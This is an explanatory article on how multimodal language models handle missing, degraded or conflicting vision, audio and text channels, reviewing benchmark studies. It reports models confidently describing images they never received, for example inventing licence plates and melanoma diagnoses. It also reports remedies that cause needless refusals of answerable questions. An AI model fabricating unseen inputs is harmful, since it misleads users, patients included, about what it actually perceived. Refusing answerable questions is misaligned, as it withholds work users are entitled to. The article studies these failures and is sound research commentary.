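# How Multimodal Language Models Weigh Vision, Audio and Text When One Channel Is Incomplete

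## Channels, pipelines and the ways evidence can be missing

A multimodal language model accepts images, sound or video as well as text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models are examples. Researchers call each kind of input a modality, or channel, and part of the models' appeal is that one channel can fill gaps in another. But a channel can arrive blank or damaged, or contain nothing about the question, and the model still has to produce a reply from whatever is left.

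Take a ten-second clip from a talk. The speaker delivers a deadpan joke: "I have always been very good with money." The soundtrack carries the audience's laughter. The transcript holds only the words, which read as a plain statement. The camera stays on the slides for nearly the whole clip, and none of the frames that reach the model shows the speaker's face. A user asks whether the speaker is joking. (The clip is made up, though Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CTM-AI*, describe a real system failing on a humour question because its frames lacked the facial expression.)

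Most people would say yes because of the laughter. Whether a model would also say yes depends first on how the clip is fed into it, before humour becomes relevant.

### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

A language model operates on a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a fragment of one), so any other input must be converted to the same form. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, describe the design that most multimodal models share. An encoder, a network already trained on images or audio, turns each patch of an image or slice of sound into a vector that summarises it. A projection layer, also called a connector, then maps that vector into the space the language model uses for its words. The simplest projection layer is a single linear map, z = Wh + b, where h is the encoder's vector, W and b are numbers fixed by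 training, and z has as many entries as the vector for a word. The language model then processes z as it would a word's vector.

Detail can already be lost in the connector. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) distinguishes two common designs: simple projections, which keep one token per image patch, and resamplers, which compress the image into a fixed number of tokens. Two influential earlier models, Flamingo and BLIP-2, use resamplers with 64 and 32 tokens respectively. In BLIP-2, a face in the corner of a wide shot has to share those 32 tokens with everything else in the image.

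A few recent models drop the encoder. Gemma-4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and uses a single linear map to turn each square (6,912 numbers, counting the three colours) into a vector of 3,840 numbers. It processes each 40 milliseconds of sound in the same way, so images and sound still become rows of tokens.

Multimodal models receive audio as a continuous stream but video as separate frames, because images take up so many tokens. The general audio encoder described in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) produces about one token for every 160 milliseconds, from the start of the recording to the end. According to Google, its Gemini models use 258 tokens for a frame at any setting above low resolution, and 32 for a full second of audio. Sending all 30 frames of every second of an ordinary video would take 464,400 tokens a minute, nearly half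 of a one-million-token context window (the amount of input a model can hold at once). Gemini therefore takes one frame per second by default, and Google warns developers that fast action may lose detail as a result. The 256,000-token window described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) has room for more than ten hours of audio but only about 400 seconds of 720p video, even at one frame per second.

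Now suppose the camera does cut to the speaker's face once, from 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, and catches a smirk. The software takes one frame per second, starting at 0, and the frames at 3 and 4 seconds both show a slide. Anyone watching the video would see the smirk, but the model receives no trace of it and no sign that anything is missing. If the cut had come half a second later, from 3.8 to 4.3 seconds, the frame at 4 seconds would have included the smirk.

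If an event lasts d seconds, is equally likely to start at any moment, and the software takes f frames per second, the probability that every frame misses it is 1 − df when df is below 1, and zero otherwise. For half a second of laughter at one frame per second, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The same laughter still produces about three audio tokens.

Events this short are easy to find when researchers look for them. For *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events in videos, then timed the decisive moments in a sample of 300. Of the 609 moments they marked, 87.7% lasted a second or less. They chose the videos for their brief events, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such events are in footage generally. Their examples include ordinary events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a button flashing after a command.

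Doubling the rate to two frames per second would guarantee at least one frame of the smirk. One frame may still not be enough, since a still of a moving thing need not show which way it moves or how often, as Liu and colleagues also point out. Extra frames also take time to process. In *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?*, Qu, Tang and colleagues (2025) give two questions about video from a body-worn camera that need different frame rates. One frame a minute is often enough to list the places the wearer visited, but a model needs far more frames to recover the order in which the wearer packed the shopping at the checkout.

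*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, September 2026) announced a mode in which Gemini searches a video in steps, choosing which stretch to load, at what frame rate, and whether to load frames, audio or transcript. Gemini could well catch the smirk this way. But its own choices now determine which evidence it has, and if it stops after reading a plain statement in the transcript, it will never load the audio of the laughter. The default is still a fixed rate of one frame per second.

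### Three pipelines, and where each one chooses

Arbitration is the step of choosing which channels to follow when those that have arrived point to different answers. Where it happens depends on how the developers built the system.

An omni-modal model processes vision, audio and text together in one network. *OmniSIFT* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the model groups image and audio tokens from the same moment into chunks, two seconds long in its own implementation. Any arbitration between the channels happens across dozens of layers of attention, the operation by which each token draws in information from other tokens, rather than in a dedicated component. Input order also matters, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The expected order for Gemma-4 12B is text, then images, then audio, so its image tokens get no information from the audio. The answer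 comes last and can draw on all three, but the user can't see from it how the model weighed them.

A cascade first converts the audio or images into text, and a language model then reasons over the text alone. Speech recognition followed by a chatbot is the familiar case. For video, the Qwen Team currently offer one module that writes detailed captions and another that writes structured notes, so that other software can use the text without processing the whole recording. Part of the arbitration in a cascade happens during this conversion, where it is easy to overlook. If the speech recogniser writes down the words but leaves out the laughter, the language model receives a plain statement, with no laughter to weigh against it. If the captioner writes "the audience laughs", the model can weigh that against the words, but without the sound it can't check whether the laugh was warm or embarrassed.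 Conversion errors also reach the model as fluent text that looks like a correct transcription.

The remaining design gives each channel to a separate model instance, called a processor, and merges their reports. One processor gets the muted video, another the soundtrack, and another the transcript. Merging answers or evidence from several channels into one answer is called fusion. Yu and colleagues compare their system with a majority vote, a debate in which a judge model rules on the final round, and a chain of layers ending in an aggregator model that reads all the reports. Arbitration happens in the merging step, though some of it can happen earlier if the processors read one another's reports and revise their own. This design is the easiest to inspect because a developer can read every report. Its weakness, which the omni-modal model doesn't share, is that the merging step usually has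 access only to the reports and not to the frames or sound, so it can't distinguish a report based on evidence from one based on nothing.

### Absent, degraded, silent, in conflict

"The video didn't help" can describe several quite different situations, and the right response differs in each.

A channel is absent when the model has no content from it, for example because the user forgot to attach the video or the file has no soundtrack. Researchers often imitate absence by blanking a channel. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) replace the soundtrack with silence, or every frame with a black one. The imitation is imperfect because a black frame still produces tokens, and a model could in principle recognise it as black, whereas an unattached image produces no tokens.

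A degraded channel carries relevant evidence in poor condition. The frames may show the speaker's face, but blurred or so small that the smirk covers only a few pixels. The audio may contain the laughter, but also the noise of a loud air conditioner. A model should still use this evidence but give it less weight.

A channel can also be intact but lack the evidence a particular question needs. The frames in the clip are sharp enough to answer a question about the slides, but they contain nothing about the speaker's expression. Similarly, every word of the transcript may be right, but written words often carry no mark of tone. This kind of gap depends on the question as much as on the channel, and it is hard to spot because nothing about the input looks wrong. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) deliberately creates it in a test condition called "independence", where one channel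 holds the deciding fact and the others hold unrelated ones.

All three count as incomplete channels. In open conflict, by contrast, two channels support different answers. Wang and colleagues call their version "contradictory". An example would be a clip in which the audience laughs while the speaker says "I'm serious, this is not a joke".

The evidence in the original clip doesn't conflict. The laughter supports "joking", while the frames and the transcript support neither answer. A careful reader would answer "joking", perhaps adding that the audience might have been laughing at something on the slide.

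### How a gap becomes a conflict

Problems arise when a model fills in missing information. Suppose the pipeline takes a majority vote among three processors, each of which must answer yes or no to "Is the speaker joking?"

The audio processor detects laughter and votes yes. The video processor receives only slides, with no face visible. It could report that, but its instructions require a verdict, so it writes that the speaker shows no sign of amusement and votes no. The text processor finds a plain statement with no wordplay and votes no. The result is two to one against a joke. Both winning votes came from channels with no evidence about whether the speaker was joking, but anyone reading the reports afterwards would see what looks like a real disagreement between video and audio.

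If the processors can abstain by reporting that the evidence is missing, the same vote is one to zero for the joke. Without abstention, weighting each vote by the processor's self-reported confidence score fixes the result only if the processors that guessed also reported low scores.

Both absent and degraded channels can lead to false evidence. If a captioner receives a black video and writes "a man speaks with a neutral expression", the next model in the cascade cannot detect that the video was blank. Similarly, a speech recogniser may replace a noisy word with a wrong one, leaving no sign in the transcript that the audio was unclear. An omni-modal model may make the same substitutions internally, without producing a caption or transcript in which they could be seen.

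Some guesses instead produce false agreement between channels. A model asked about the speaker's expression, with laughter on the soundtrack and no face in the frames, may infer, perhaps correctly, that the speaker is smiling. But if a later step counts the smile as visual evidence for the joke, it has counted the laughter twice. Chen and colleagues call a question about a channel they have removed "ill-posed". A correct answer to such a question shows only that the model could infer it from another source.

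### What exactly went wrong

Say a model answers that the speaker is not joking. There are at least three different failures that could lie behind that.

The system may have misperceived a channel, such as by mistaking the laughter for coughing. It may have perceived everything correctly but relied on the wrong channel, following the transcript's flat wording despite detecting the laughter. Or it may have failed to abstain at some stage, as the video processor did when it described the mood of a face without having an image of it.

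Each failure needs a different remedy. Misperception calls for a better encoder or a cleaner recording. A bad choice calls for a change in the arbitration, through training, a different way of merging reports, or a written instruction about which channel to trust. For a failure to abstain, the developer has to make "I can't tell from this" an acceptable reply. This takes some care, because the transcript of almost any joke leaves out tone, and a system that withheld its answer whenever one channel lacked evidence would hardly ever answer. A processor with no evidence should abstain, but the system as a whole should do so only when no channel settles the question, or when good evidence conflicts and there is no basis for choosing between the conflicting reports.

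The missed smirk from 3.3 to 3.8 seconds doesn't belong under any of these headings, because the model never received it and so couldn't misread it. Liu and colleagues have people judge whether the sampled frames contain enough to answer the question, which is a sensible first check. The wrong answer to the original question looks the same whatever the cause, so one can then test each channel alone. If a model identifies the laughter from the soundtrack alone but answers "not joking" once the transcript is added, it can hear the laughter but chooses wrongly between the two channels. If it has only the slides and still describes the speaker's expression, it is failing to abstain.

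## No image at all: models that describe pictures they were never given

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models usually described a picture even when they were given none. A missing image ought to be the easiest gap for a model to handle, because "I don't see an attachment" is always a correct reply.

A model shows the mirage effect when it describes visual features without having received any image, and without expressing doubt or stating that it is assuming something. Ordinary hallucination is a smaller error. If a model adds a dog to its description of a photograph of an empty park, it has a detail wrong, but anyone can check the description against the photograph. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself, and its later conclusions depend on that invention. Those conclusions can still be correct. For example, a model asked whether a chest X-ray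 shows a broken rib can answer "no" without the X-ray and be right most of the time.

### Two hundred questions with nothing attached

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, brain scans, tissue slides, birds, circuit diagrams, floor plans, crowds, handwriting and licence plates. They sent each question as text alone through developer APIs, with no other instructions. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image.

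GPT-5 then judged the replies. Any reply that mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty passed, and all others counted as mirages. This rule is crude because a refusal to give medical advice would count as a mirage, while a long invented description containing one "possibly" might not.

The team tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average across the categories, the models confidently described images they had not been given more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked about the same nonexistent tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, both in textbook-like detail.

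The researchers then added an instruction of a kind common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The rate at which most models described images they were never given rose to between 90% and 100%. Putting "Number of attachments: 1" before the question also raised the rates sharply. The consumer chat versions of these models mentioned the missing image more often than the developer versions did, until the researchers added the line about attachments.

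### From a failed upload to a diagnosis

Suppose someone photographs a mole in a skin-checking app and the upload fails. The app always sends one photo with each question, so its message still lists one attachment. The message also includes instructions to describe the mole and mark the final diagnosis so that the app can extract it. The model receives only this text.

Asadi and colleagues sent Gemini 3 Pro almost exactly this message 200 times each for a mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were both common, but replies naming a specific disease outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most frequent diagnoses. In the app, the extracted word could be "melanoma", supported by a description of an irregular border.

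If an image is lost before it reaches the model, no error message appears, because a question without an image is a valid request and the reply has the form the app expects. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* adds that software built on model APIs makes it hard to verify that the image arrived. A user who took a photograph has no reason to doubt that the model received it. A false all-clear is just as hard to spot. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that nobody had attached, GPT-5 wrote a structured report reporting no acute abnormality.

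The 200 runs are better evidence of what Gemini invents than of how often a real app would fail this way. The researchers told Gemini that there was an attachment, which they had already found makes mirages more likely, and asked for a diagnosis.

### Benchmark scores with the pictures removed

The same team tested four models on six standard visual benchmarks with the images or video frames removed. They define a mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On average across the benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

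The paper gives enough detail to compare scores directly for three of the models on three of the benchmarks. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions, and MMMU-Pro covers college subjects. The last column gives accuracy with images on a "cleaned" benchmark, from which the team removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly without the image.

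| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
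| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Asadi and colleagues' own results for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit their claim that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. On MicroVQA, the model scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, the gain was also larger than the score without images.

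Chance also inflates the mirage score. On a yes/no benchmark, random guessing gets 50%, so a model that scores 75% with images would get a mirage score of 67% by guessing without them. But chance doesn't explain every result in the table. Guessing among MicroVQA's five options would get about 20%, and GPT-5.1 scored more than twice that. The prompts for the multiple-choice tests also told the models to pick one answer, so these scores show how much the text reveals about the answers, but little about whether a model would have declined if allowed to.

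Cleaning has a similar problem. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. Cleaning removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to five other models and found that it flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% expected from random guessing. It also flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, which is more informative because lucky guesses are rare on those questions.

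The cleaned scores do show that images matter on some benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the models correctly answered about 70% of the questions that none of them could answer without the image. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored below chance. This could be because the model mostly repeats the answer it would give without the image, and the cleaned set contains only questions for which that answer is wrong.

In one test, the team trained a text-only language model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. This shows that the wording and structure of the questions contain enough clues for a top score. The result doesn't measure the model's skill in radiology, because the model had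 practised on the benchmark's style of question and the radiologists presumably had not.

### Mirages when the image is present

A model that has received an X-ray may still answer from the question alone, and its reply may not show this. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this in *Mirage Probes* from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the input.

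To get labelled examples, the researchers put each question to a model twice, with and without its image. If the two answers matched and their wording was very similar (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts), they labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like". If the model answered the question without the image by saying it needed one, they labelled the reply given with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out ambiguous cases. To keep topic or style from revealing the label, they also had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times. Sometimes a rewording flipped the label, which gave them a pair of replies with opposite labels about the same image and practically the same question.

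Next they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the activations. The basic probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the vector of activations, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Random guessing would score 50%. On the paired examples, probes trained on activations from the residual stream (the vector that each layer takes as input and adds to) scored 65–75% for Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, and 57–72% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. The highest score at any site was 81%, for the Qwen model on radiology questions.

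A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored between 45% and 67%. On radiology questions, the residual-stream probes beat it by about 13 points in both models, which is decent evidence that the activations contain information the words don't. The margin was sometimes tiny on other questions. On MedXpertQA, the Ovis probe scored 68% and the word classifier 67%, with only 18 samples in the paired data.

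Another probe used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, and reached 97% accuracy for Ovis on radiology questions. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the label depends on whether the model's replies with and without the image are nearly identical or one is a refusal, and the activations come largely from processing those same replies.

The label is also only a proxy for whether the model used the image. Suppose a model answers "normal" without an X-ray, then receives an X-ray of healthy lungs, uses it properly and answers "normal" in much the same words. The method labels the second answer mirage-like, although the model used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their evidence correlational. They haven't shown that changing the activations they found would change how a model uses its images.

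They also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the visual channel and answers from the text. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. As evidence, they measured how much the question's text raises the log-probability of the right answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the text raised it on MMMU-Pro (by an average of 1.20) but lowered it on the radiology benchmark (by 0.41), where mirage-like replies were still common. They hypothesize that the model may have used an imagined picture there, since the text wasn't pointing towards the right answer.

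### Why a model answers anyway

Models often answer correctly without the image because of clues in the question's wording and patterns in the benchmarks. Training more plausibly explains why a model describes a licence plate it was never shown, since no clue in the question could reveal the number.

Ahmed and colleagues set out the argument mathematically. Training lowers a loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the correct answer. The difference in average loss between the best possible model and the best model that ignores images is I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V), where Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, and H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If "no" is correct for 95% of yes-or-no questions of some type and the image always settles the answer, ignoring the image raises the average loss by only 0.20 (−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05), compared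 with 0.69 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the text predicts most answers.

Ahmed and colleagues also point out that ordinary training data has no questions with the image missing, so training doesn't determine what the model should do in that case. They propose that the model in effect fills in the most likely image for the question and answers about that. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why models describe so many melanomas when no image is given.

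One of their experiments supports the training explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, extra training on ordinary examples, each with the right image and a correct answer. Its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. Most of the training answers were only a few words long, so the model may partly have learned to answer briefly without expressing doubt. Instructing the model to answer directly, without the extra training, raised the rate to 90%.

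Question format seems to matter too, perhaps because a list of options encourages a model to pick one. The same team put 4,751 questions without images to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the models gave a real answer to 86% of the multiple-choice microscopy questions and almost never declined. They declined 49% of the time on questions about text in photographs, which were mostly open-ended.

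Asadi and colleagues think more than guessing is involved. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. The model had the same clues either way, so they infer that it works differently when it acts as if an image were present. But they tested only one model with one added instruction, so the drop could also be a side effect of the new wording.

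Some newer models had higher rates than their predecessors, and The Decoder concludes from this that stronger language skills make the problem worse. But Ahmed and colleagues found that in the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate on blank and wrong images fell with model size, from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion.

### Getting a model to decline

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to check the image first. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models with black images and images unrelated to the question. Under an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt in about 76% of these cases, Kimi-K3 in 92% and GPT-5.4 in 97%. When the prompt also told the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, the three models wrongly accepted it in 15%, 16% and 24% of cases. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a weaker model, still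 accepted 79%.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The first set of figures comes from a judge that read only the replies and checked them for uncertainty. When Ahmed and colleagues compared a judge of this type with human annotators, it labelled 49% of replies as mirages and the humans labelled 25%, partly because the judge penalised models that correctly described the wrong picture. These studies did not test any of the leading models of December 2026, so it is unclear how much the problem has since shrunk.

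Asking a model to check the image first can also make it refuse too often. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a prompt to classify the image before answering cut mirages to under 1%, but the model then withheld answers on 71% of questions that came with the right image.

Miah and colleagues prefer an external detector. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to measure how closely parts of the image correspond to the question, and blocks the answer if the match is poor. On its own, the detector let through 10% of the blank and unrelated images. But when a chest X-ray question was paired with another patient's chest X-ray, its score was no better than chance at identifying the mismatch.

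Ahmed and colleagues instead retrained the models. They paired each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and taught the model to decline in the last three cases. Across ten open models, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training on unanswerable questions about correct images did not produce this drop, so the model apparently needs to be trained on blank and wrong images. The retraining also caused needless refusals. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of answerable questions it declined rose from about 3% to an average of 15%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals.

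Detecting a missing image file doesn't require any of these methods, because the software can count the attachments before it sends the question. That check can't catch a file that is blank or shows another patient's lungs.

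## Silent soundtracks, black frames and false captions: the MMA-Bench tests

When a video is missing one channel, a model can often guess the missing content from another. Chen and colleagues built MMA-Bench to measure how often models do this and which channel they follow when picture, sound and text conflict.

MMA-Bench started from 20,371 clips, most of them about ten seconds long, from AudioSet, a public collection of YouTube videos labelled by sound. Dropping sounds that were ambiguous, too finely divided or without a visible source left 3,518 clips. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open omni-modal model, then answered four yes/no questions about each clip, such as whether the sound was clearly audible, and 1,102 clips passed all four. Manual checks reduced these to 658 clips in which the object making the sound is visible and no other sound competes with it. Each clip also has a copy with its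 soundtrack replaced by one from a different kind of clip, which brings the total to 1,316 clips. They cover 49 sound classes.

The model answers two questions about every clip, choosing from a list of classes. One is which class best describes the visual content, and the other is which best describes the sound. If the video shows a church bell swinging while the audio is a dog barking, the correct answers are the bell and the dog, respectively.

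Qwen2.5-Omni-7B helped to choose the clips, so the benchmark should favour it, but it answered only 46.6% of the audio questions correctly on unaltered clips. Confirming that a bell is audible is evidently much easier than picking "bell" from a long list.

### Silence and black frames

Replacing the sound with silence only slightly reduced the models' accuracy on questions about the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.5%, and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite's fell by about one percentage point.

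An audio question about a silent clip has no correct answer on the list, but the benchmark still gives a point for naming the sound that the researchers removed. Every clip shows the object that made the sound, so a model that sees a dog, for example, can earn the point by answering "dog".

The paper's text gives scores of 46.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 59.2% for Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite on these questions. Both match the models' scores with the sound intact, so they may be errors, and a table in the same paper gives Qwen 54.4%. All three scores are far above the roughly 2% expected from random picks among 49 classes, so the models were inferring the sound from the picture. This resembles the mirage effect, except that the models have a real picture to guess from.

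Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 60.4% on audio questions with the sound intact and 95.6% with the sound removed. If it had always named the sound of the visible object, it would have scored about 95% both times. So it uses the soundtrack when there is one, and often picks the wrong label as a result.

Black frames had a larger effect. With the sound intact, accuracy on audio questions fell from 46.6% to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 57.4% to 44.7% for Qwen3-Omni-30B, so both models had been using the picture to answer some of these questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B also used the sound to name the object in 45.3% of the blacked-out videos.

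### When the soundtrack belongs to another clip

Swapping the soundtrack creates open conflict. The table gives the accuracy that Chen and colleagues report on matching and swapped clips.

| Model | Visual question, matching | Visual question, swapped | Audio question, matching | Audio question, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.9% | 95.3% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 96.7% | 91.9% | 57.2% | 9.4% |
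| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 94.9% | 94.1% | 59.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 25.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 18.5% |
| PandaGPT | 28.8% | 29.8% | 13.1% | 1.2% |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 mix sound and picture, so they answer questions about either one less accurately when the two don't match. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and PandaGPT stay about as accurate on the picture, but their accuracy on the sound falls to between 1% and 4%. Chen and colleagues call that near-random, but a model that always named the visible object would also score close to zero, because that answer is always wrong on a swapped clip.

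The drop from matching to swapped clips combines two effects, the loss of a helpful picture and the addition of a misleading one. The black-frame scores are a better baseline for how well a model identifies sounds from audio alone. When a contradictory picture replaces the black frames, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B falls 8.5 points, from 33.7% to 25.2%, and Qwen3-Omni-30B falls about 30 points, from 44.7% to 14.6%. The smaller model's main problem is that it can't identify most of the sounds even without a misleading picture, while the larger one identifies many more but gets most of those wrong when the picture contradicts them. *AVI-Bench* (2026) reports a similar effect, with most models doing better on its conflict questions once the misleading channel was removed.

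Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measured more directly how much the image affects answers about sound. They took two samples with the same question, such as "Is there a cello sound?", but different answers, and combined the two images and two soundtracks in all four ways. For each combination they computed a margin, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. E_A is the average change in the margin when only the sound changes, and E_V is the average change when only the image changes. Their Shortcut Index, |E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|), should be 0 for a question about sound and is 0.5 if image and sound matter equally. A version of Qwen2.5-Omni with some extra training scored 0.56 on held-out questions, so the image affected its answers about sound slightly more than the sound did.

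### A one-line caption and 10,000 stray tokens

Text can mislead a model even when picture and sound agree. Chen and colleagues put a short false caption before the question, such as "Video_caption: Vehicle" for a clip with no vehicle in it. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 37.8% on visual questions and from 46.6% to 12.0% on audio questions. These drops were larger than those caused by a false soundtrack or picture.

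The paper's conclusion that all multimodal models rely too much on text is too broad for the stronger ones. On visual questions, the false caption lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by only 1.9 points and Qwen3-Omni-30B's by 0.6, though it lowered Gemini-2.0-Flash's by 16.9. Scores on questions about sound fell much more, by up to 22.7 points among the larger models.

The researchers also added 10,000 random tokens of text unrelated to the clip. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost 13 points on visual questions and 12 on audio questions. The filler doesn't support any particular answer, so the drop looks more like trouble finding the evidence than misplaced reliance on text.

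### What attention weights can and can't show

Chen and colleagues looked for causes inside the models by recording attention weights on 100 clips. These weights measure how much each token draws on the others. Text tokens received 81% of the total attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 56% in VideoLLaMA2.

They then left the text out and compared how much attention video and audio tokens each received under the visual question and under the audio question. They measured the difference with Cohen's d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / s, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average attention weights under the visual and audio questions and s is their pooled standard deviation. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, d was positive for video tokens and negative for audio tokens, so the model shifted its attention towards the channel the question asked about. The shift was larger on swapped clips and in deeper layers. In VideoLLaMA2, the shift was about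 the same whether or not the channels agreed.

The shift was also small. The highest value for video tokens on swapped clips was about 0.6. If the two sets of weights followed bell curves of equal width, the curves would still overlap by 76%.

These measurements are consistent with the idea that models attend too little to the right channel, but they can't establish it. A high attention weight shows that the model used a token, but not what information it took from the token or whether the answer would have changed without it. The 81% figure is particularly hard to interpret because the text includes the question and the list of classes, which any model needs in order to answer, and because text tokens that come after the video may already carry information from it.

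Blocking attention and checking whether the answer changes is a stronger test. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, did this with the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They used 500 clips, half with swapped soundtracks, and a language model scored Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of the sound against human captions. The descriptions scored 60% on matching clips and 23% on swapped ones. In one clip, a helicopter flew over a city while the soundtrack contained a baby crying and a child talking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct".

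On swapped clips, the researchers then blocked the generated words from attending to the video, across nine neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the deepest layers improved descriptions of the sound by about 50% in relative terms. Blocking attention to the audio did not similarly improve descriptions of the picture. This is good evidence that the picture was suppressing information about the sound that the model had already extracted.

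They also decoded the audio tokens' internal vectors into words. On swapped clips, those words captured 61.4% of what there was to hear. That figure is based on individual words and the 23% is based on a finished description, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what gets lost.

### Detected in the middle layers, overwritten near the end

In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in VideoLLaMA 2 the loss happens. They switched off attention heads (the parallel units within each attention layer) one at a time in layers 14 to 27, using 100 clips with conflicting sound and picture. Twenty-one heads, clustered in layers 15 to 18, seemed to help the model handle the conflict, because switching them off led to more failed yes/no answers.

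Next they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-predicting step to the vector h at an earlier layer: p = softmax(W · norm(h)), where W is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into word scores. The leading answer stopped changing at around layer 25.5. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs*, which reports the same measurements, concludes that the model detects the conflict early and overwrites it while generating. On this account, "prior dominance" means that the model gives a habitual answer despite the evidence.

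The idea fits Selvakumar and colleagues' results, but the evidence for it is weak. A head counted as helpful if switching it off raised the failure rate by 0.01, or one reply in 100. Any reply that didn't exactly match the expected "Yes" or "No" counted as a failure, so a head that only helps the model keep to the format could count as helpful. This network may also normally reach its final answer late, whether or not the channels conflict. Sudheer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and suggest damping layers 20 to 24 to see whether the earlier signal then reaches the output.

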